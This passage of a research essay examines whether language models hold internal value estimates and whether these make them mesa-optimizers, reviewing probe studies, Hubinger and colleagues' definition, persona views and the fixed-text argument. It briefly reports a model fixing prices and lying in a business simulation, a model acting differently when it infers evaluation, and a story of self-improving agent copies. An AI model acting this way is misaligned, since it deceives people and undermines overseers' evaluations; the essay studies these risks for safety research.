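| Positive or negative valence | Already present, with little effect on choices | Affects choices from preference training onwards |
| Welfare axis | Reported in pretrain-only models | Responds to repeated rejection |

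For the comparison in the first row, Jiang and colleagues scored 57,432 prompts from a public chatbot site. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, a third of the highest-scoring prompts asked the model to extract information from a given text, while none of the lowest-scoring prompts did. The base version of Qwen3-8B didn't show this pattern or similar ones.

Jiang and colleagues scored both versions with the axis from the post-trained model, so that result does not show that the value axis comes from post-training. The base model may represent value along another direction. Pretraining also does less to make a model treat a prompt as a task it is about to perform, since the text that follows a question on a web page is often another question. Jiang and colleagues say they did not study whether pretraining or post-training produces the mechanism. Building a new axis from the base model's activations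 on the same 300 games would be a simple next step.

However, RL doesn't seem to have created the value neurons from nothing. Xu and colleagues trained probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and on two versions of it that other researchers had trained with RL. Of the 1 percent of coordinates that mattered most to each probe, the base model shared about 44 percent with one RL version and 45 percent with the other. Two random sets of that size would share only about 1 percent. But unusually large activations would produce the same overlap if they affected which coordinates the probes selected and stayed in the same places during RL. The overlap also doesn't show how accurate the information is in the base model, only where it is.

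*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides the clearest comparison across stages of training, although it studies valence (how positive or negative something is) rather than success. Berg and Kaiser changed the valence of a model's activations without changing the text, and measured how much this affected its later choices. They used OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The valence direction was almost the same in the base model as in the later versions, but the base model's choices hardly depended on it. That dependence appeared only with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favor one response over another. The final RL stage slightly weakened it.

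Valence was decodable from pretraining onward, but the model began to use it for choices only in post-training. A base model might also fail this test because it is bad at following instructions to choose. In a related study, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 models. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, this direction separated painful situations from others about as well in base models as in post-trained ones, and about as well in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion.

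Post-training can also change what a value direction responds to. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked their word from 27 to 88 percent. It also raised the share of trials in which that word scored highest on the value axis from 21 to 36.2 percent, although nothing in the training referred to value. When the researchers told a trained copy to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as if they had steered it towards high value.

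The size of the change suggests a limited connection between the axis and the choice. In almost two thirds of trials, some other word still scored higher than the one the copy had learned to pick. The increase also appeared only when the word was in the assistant's response. In the user's list, the rate barely changed, from 19.3 to 20.2 percent in the ten copies tested. So DPO raised a word's score more after the model had chosen it than before, when the score could have guided the choice.

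Recent base models are also imperfect evidence of what human text alone teaches, because modern pretraining data include a lot of text written by language models, some of it reasoning from models trained by RL. The models in *Diversity or Precision?*, for example, were trained on some synthetic text before their own RL began. A reasoning model trained by RL often stops to check its work and abandons an approach that is failing. A base model that learns to predict this text imitates behavior that came from rewards, much as Leela's network imitates a search. It could learn to estimate success this way without receiving any reward itself.

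Models trained only on older text would avoid this problem. Africa lists a "vintage" model and a modern counterpart among the maze experiments still in progress. If the welfare axis appears in the vintage model, text written by other models can't be the reason. If it doesn't appear, the result will be harder to interpret, because old books also contain far less code and fewer worked solutions with corrections. A model that fails to learn the maze may also show no axis. It would be more informative to train two models on the same modern text, except with everything written by language models removed for one of them, and compare how well probes predict the success of each model's own attempts at the same questions.

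## Whether a learned value estimate makes a mesa-optimizer

A language model could estimate how well its work is going without using that estimate to choose its words. Whether the estimate is an early part of a mesa-optimizer depends on what the rest of the network does with it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defined it specifically enough to compare with the experiments.

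### The definition in four parts

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. (In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave "mesa" as Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta".)

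Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the reward that perfect inverse RL would recover from a system's behavior. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, such as a reward of 1 for behaving like a bottle cap. The endogenous reward is also a behavioral objective, so it is not evidence of a mesa-objective.

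Researchers can check the definition in parts:

- The network generates several options.
- An objective inside the network scores them.
- The scores determine which option becomes the output.
- The objective stays the same across contexts.

The fourth part, a coherent objective, is not in the wording of the definition, but the safety concern depends on it. A network whose objective changed with every prompt would not push events in any consistent direction. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that uses search will have a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

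A value estimate supplies at most the second part. In the earlier chess example, the three moves had win chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. A network might predict a player with β = 10 by computing these values and applying a softmax, which gives the best move a probability of 60 percent. That network has options, scores and a rule that turns scores into outputs. If the record shows a player who is trying to lose, the same network can reverse the sign of the scores and give the worst move a probability of 88 percent. It uses the win chances in both games, but it has no fixed preference between winning and losing.

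### Least squares inside a network

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for a process that has little to do with preferences. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, each generated by a hidden rule. They proposed that the network fits a small linear model Φ in its activations as it reads, using gradient descent to reduce

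L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where the sum covers all the neighboring pairs seen so far. Suppose the sequence begins 1, 2, 4 and Φ starts at 0. With a step size of 0.1, three gradient steps take Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predictions for the next item are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the right answer of 8.

They proved that a single layer of linear attention can perform one such step, provided that each position holds both the current item and the previous one. Trained networks learned to arrange their inputs this way. After the first layer, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the current position. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves the stronger result that next-token training leads a one-layer linear transformer to perform exactly one gradient step if the starting items of the sequences satisfy a certain condition.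 The network recovers the true distribution only under a stricter condition.

This process arguably fits the definition, since it repeatedly improves a candidate model according to an internal objective and uses the result to produce the output. But the objective is accuracy on the sequence so far. If each number in the sequence doubles, the network predicts 8 after 4 only because 8 comes next in the pattern. The work shows that next-token training can produce an optimization procedure inside a network, but not that the procedure ranks outcomes as better or worse, as a value function does.

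### Why prediction might reward search

An imperfect predictor can sometimes improve by looking ahead. Suppose a poet is about to end a line with a color, and a rough predictor gives "orange" a probability of 60 percent and "red" 40 percent. Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so say the poet would find a good rhyme 10 percent of the time after "orange" and 60 percent of the time after "red". Given that the finished couplet rhymes, the predictor should change its probabilities to 20 percent for "orange" and 80 percent for "red". If those are the true frequencies, the change lowers its average loss on that word from 0.84 to 0.50.

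This is the same calculation as for the first letter of a game known to end in a win, except that success here means finding a rhyme. People tend to publish work that succeeded, so a predictor of published work can use estimates of how likely each option is to succeed.

A network could compute those estimates by search. Beam search, a standard method for generating text, extends several partial continuations and keeps only the most probable few at each step. A network that learned to do something similar internally might reuse it for other problems in its training text, such as chess puzzles whose solution is a forced win.

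There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often. An exact predictor gains nothing from search, because its probabilities already take later text into account. An imperfect one could instead learn a rule that takes less computation, such as that poets avoid ending lines with "orange". Look-ahead also becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes, because writers keep adding things that nobody could have guessed from the earlier text.

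Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training favors search over ready-made rules. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible behaviors. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in any situation, and it divides the rest among N situations that each need different behavior. Each situation then receives

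(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the total budget P is 100, and getting x bits from search uses f(x) = x² of it. With four situations, the best choice of x is 2, and each situation gets 24 bits from ready-made rules and 2 from search. With 20 situations, the best choice is 10, which uses the whole budget on search. Internet text covers a huge variety of situations, so the formula seems to predict search in language models.

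But the toy model leaves out the computation needed to run the search. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to favor rules worked out in advance, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Gradient descent also has to reach the search procedure through a series of improvements, but half of a search procedure may be useless, as half of the path-tracing procedure was in the path-star graph.

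Predicting people could also lead to search indirectly. People often weigh options before they act, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that models this process may be able to reuse the same machinery to make its own choices.

Prediction may require more ability than the people who wrote the text had. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry is a product followed by its two prime factors. Someone who writes "8,633, 89, 97" can start with the primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Predicting which mistakes a person will make also requires knowledge that the person lacks, and a model has only a single pass to predict each word of a text that may have taken hours to write. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this reasoning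 to argue that the smartest human writers don't set a ceiling on what a language model can learn.

Yudkowsky is right that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but this doesn't settle whether training gets that far or what kind of mechanism would result. Some commenters on the post objected that its title describes what the networks are, while the argument concerns only the task that trains them. By the same argument, a strong predictor of chess games could evaluate positions better than the players do, especially if the records include results. This gives no reason to think the network would want either player to win.

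### Attaching an estimate to the model's own choices

The case for treating value estimates as precursors to mesa-optimizers is strongest for models that are later trained with RL. RL strengthens whatever leads to reward, and a base model may already have an estimate of success that barely affects its outputs. Connecting that estimate to the outputs could take much less training than learning one from scratch. This fits the OLMo results, where the model's choices came to depend on its valence direction only with preference training.

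Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report a case in which a post-trained model's preferences affect more than the assistant's replies. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers and the other among those it least prefers. In one example, heads led to a question about dice and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

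The experiment had 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and switching which task went with heads. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the results it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50 percent.

An accurate predictor should treat heads and tails as equally likely, so post-training made the model's predictions less accurate here by biasing them towards one outcome. The bias appears even in the user's part of the conversation, which post-training doesn't teach the model to write. We would expect this if a value estimate had begun to influence the output. A simpler possible explanation is that post-training lowered the probability of any words that lead towards harmful content, without the model comparing the two outcomes. The output probabilities alone can't distinguish between these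 explanations.

### Values that belong to characters

A predictor needs information about people's goals to predict their actions, whether or not it has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference that hurts her chances. To write this, the model needs some information about both characters' conflicting goals. Training text contains many such conflicts. A network that represents all of these goals can't be pursuing all of them, and we have no more reason to assume it pursues any particular one than to assume a novelist shares a villain's aims.

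Marks and colleagues build on this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers, including janus (2022). In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Taming Simulators* likewise treats models trained on prediction as simulators rather than agents, but allows that agents may emerge among the characters they simulate or through RL.

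The view most favorable to safety compares the network to an operating system. The network runs the simulation and has no goals, so any pursuit of goals comes from the characters. On the opposite view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those aims. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't settle the question, but some of it counts against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer notebook file, much as a base model would, and showed no sign of a goal that persisted outside the chat.

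A model can also state a goal because it fits the character the model is playing. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded making paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often use this example.

The Assistant could easily inherit its ability to pursue goals in the same way. A base model can already simulate people who make plans and adapt them to circumstances, so post-training can reuse this ability instead of building a new one. If so, a value estimate in a post-trained model would measure how well things are going for the Assistant.

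However, a goal can still cause harm when it belongs to a character. To simulate someone who makes plans, a network may have to generate options and score them for that person. In a base model, the person changes with the text, and so does the objective. Post-training keeps the same character across millions of conversations, so it could supply the stable objective that a base model lacks. The character can also behave badly in pursuit of a goal. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business under instructions to maximize profits, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

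Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate "router" view, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. If post-training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to estimate how engaging each character would be and switch to the best one. This mechanism would meet all four parts of the definition of an optimizer, with the characters as the options and the value estimate as the score, even if every character were harmless and none had the goal of engaging anyone. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and its goal to be predictable from the training.

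We don't know how well this account will hold up. The summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer post-training will make them less like characters.

### The fixed-text argument

The loss itself is another reason to expect pretraining to be benign. The text in next-token training is already written, so the probability that a network gives to one word doesn't affect which words it sees next. The network therefore can't lower its later losses by influencing what happens.

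Suppose the next word in a story is "storm" half the time and "calm" half the time. The rest of the story is harder to predict after "storm", with a loss of 5 compared with 1 after "calm". A network that could choose the next word would reduce its average loss on the rest of the story from 3 to 1 by always choosing "calm". But in training, the text determines the next word. If the network raises the probability of "calm" to 90 percent, half of the stories still continue with "storm", so its average loss on the rest of the story remains 3. Its average loss on the word itself rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Next-token training therefore doesn't reward steering the story, and it penalizes a network that shifts its predictions to do so.

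The difference from RL shows up in the gradients. Write sₕ for the text before token aₕ. To lower the next-token loss, training changes the weights in the direction

Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ)

with every sₕ and aₕ taken from the training text. A basic RL method instead uses

Σₕ Gₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ)

where the network has chosen the tokens itself and Gₕ is the total reward that followed token aₕ. In RL, a token therefore gets credit for what it led to. In next-token training, every token has the same weight, whatever came after it.

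Training can encourage pre-caching, so a network can learn to store information that will help it predict a storm, but the loss does not reward it for preventing the storm.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token predictors to human brains using predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and adjusts itself when it is wrong. The comparison is a good reason not to infer what a system is from the task that trained it. But it doesn't show that prediction from fixed text would produce goals. Humans pursue goals, and they learn only partly by prediction. They also learn from rewards, and their actions change what they sense next, neither of which is true of a network in pretraining.

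### Replies to the fixed-text argument

The text is fixed during a single training run, but models now help write the text that trains their successors. If a model has a habit that appears in its writing, and this writing enters the next model's training text, the next model will learn the habit because doing so lowers its loss. Marks and colleagues think descriptions of earlier chatbots already influence the characters that current models play.

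This kind of feedback can spread a habit without rewarding the first model for spreading it, since no gradient reaches the first model's weights. But people do some of the selecting. If they publish the model-written answers that worked and discard the rest, habits that lead to success will become more common in the training text. Over several generations of models, this could have some of the effects of RL, even though every training run used only the next-token loss.

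A prediction can also cause what it predicts. A widely read forecast of a bank run may cause one, and a language model's prediction of how an AI will behave becomes the AI's behavior when the model is generating the AI's words. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining text made the final assistant behave worse.

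A model can make self-fulfilling predictions without a value estimate. According to the fixed-text argument, the loss won't reward a model for picking a prediction because of its effects. But if two predictions would each come true once made, training for accuracy doesn't favor either one. Any small preference elsewhere in the network could then decide between them without making the model less accurate.

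Training doesn't fully determine what a network does in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both would earn the same reward in training. Generating text is a new situation for a language model, because it now reads its own words instead of a human's. While a network is only predicting fixed text, its representation of a later word, such as "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a guess about the writer's plan. The same representation works as a plan during generation because it affects which words the network writes.

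Planning can appear in a deployed model even though training never rewarded it for steering anything. This is probably the strongest reply, because it requires no feedback between models and follows from how people ordinarily use them. But the reply doesn't show that the model chooses a plan because of the plan's value. If the model generalizes as a predictor, it will plan lines that end in "rabbit" about as often as a human poet would.

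A predictor without goals can produce an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a text predictor whose user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by the next day. The model's first answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that queries the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. The model writes this program because it is a good answer to the question. In the story's darker version, the user runs the program, and copies of it begin to improve themselves and coordinate with each other.

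The story is fiction, and much of it depends on how capable the model is. But similar systems exist, such as Leela's search program and the program that chose a robot's actions partly by probe score. Different parts of such a system may generate the options, score them and select one. Researchers who looked only inside the network could correctly conclude that it wasn't a mesa-optimizer, even though the whole system was designed to be an optimizer.

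### The experiments compared with the definition

The table applies the four parts to the main experiments. The last row describes a network trained by RL, for comparison.

| Experiment | Several options | Internal score | Score selects the output | Same objective across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (von Oswald and colleagues) | One model, improved in steps | Prediction error | Yes | Yes, for number sequences |
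| Subgoals in the grid | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Subgoal changes with the task |
| Robot success probe | From an outside program | Decodable | Only in the outside program | Poor on unseen RobotWin tasks |
| Leela | Several lines of play | No shared score for lines found | Not shown | Chess only |
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two candidate words | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
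| Llama's two-step game | Two, from the prompt | Correlates with learned values | Removing a TD feature worsens play | Unclear |
| Value axis in Qwen3-8B | Words in a list | Yes, though perhaps of confidence | Not when choosing a word | Games, mathematics and code |
| Welfare axis | Not tested | Correlates with success | Steering changes tone and refusals | Mazes, questions and conversations |
| Claude's coin flips | Two, from the prompt | Not identified | Output favors the preferred result | 50 versions of one test |
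| Sokoban network (RL) | Alternative paths | Strength of activations | Yes | Sokoban only |

Many of the gaps exist because nobody has reported the relevant test, so they aren't evidence against a mesa-optimizer. The value axis is an exception, because researchers tested whether it guides a choice between words and found that it didn't. Among networks trained only on prediction, the least-squares networks come closest to meeting the definition, but their objective is prediction itself. The Sokoban network comes closest among those whose objective ranks outcomes, but it learned from rewards.

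### Results that would move each side

The most direct evidence for a precursor to a mesa-optimizer would come from swapping values inside a base model. Researchers would find a choice where the model represents two options and a value for each, then swap the values and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. If the model switched its choice, the values would be selecting the output. If the same direction in the model's activations worked in chess, fiction and code, regardless of what the characters wanted, the objective would be stable as well. A base model that showed both results would be hard to explain as a simulator.

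The coin-flip test could show whether later training connects an existing value estimate to the model's output. Researchers could run it on each of OLMo's released versions, with and without the valence direction. If the preference for one side of the coin appeared during preference training and disappeared when the direction was removed, the result would support the precursor account. If the preference remained, some other mechanism would have to explain it, such as a general avoidance of harmful text.

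The same test could also show whose preference it is. Researchers could instruct a post-trained model to play an assistant that loves the tasks Claude usually dislikes. If the model starts to favor the coin's other side, the preference belongs to the character. If it plays the new character convincingly but still favors the original side, something outside the character is influencing the output, as the shoggoth and router views allow.

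A small experiment could test the fixed-text argument. Researchers could train networks on artificial stories in which two words are equally common but lead to continuations that differ greatly in difficulty. If the argument is right, a network will give each word a probability of about 50 percent, both when it reads the stories and when it continues its own. A consistent preference for the word with the easier continuation, across many networks and after swapping which word that is, would show that steering can arise without an incentive. Training a second set of networks with RL, using their later prediction accuracy as the reward, would show what the preference looks like when training rewards it.
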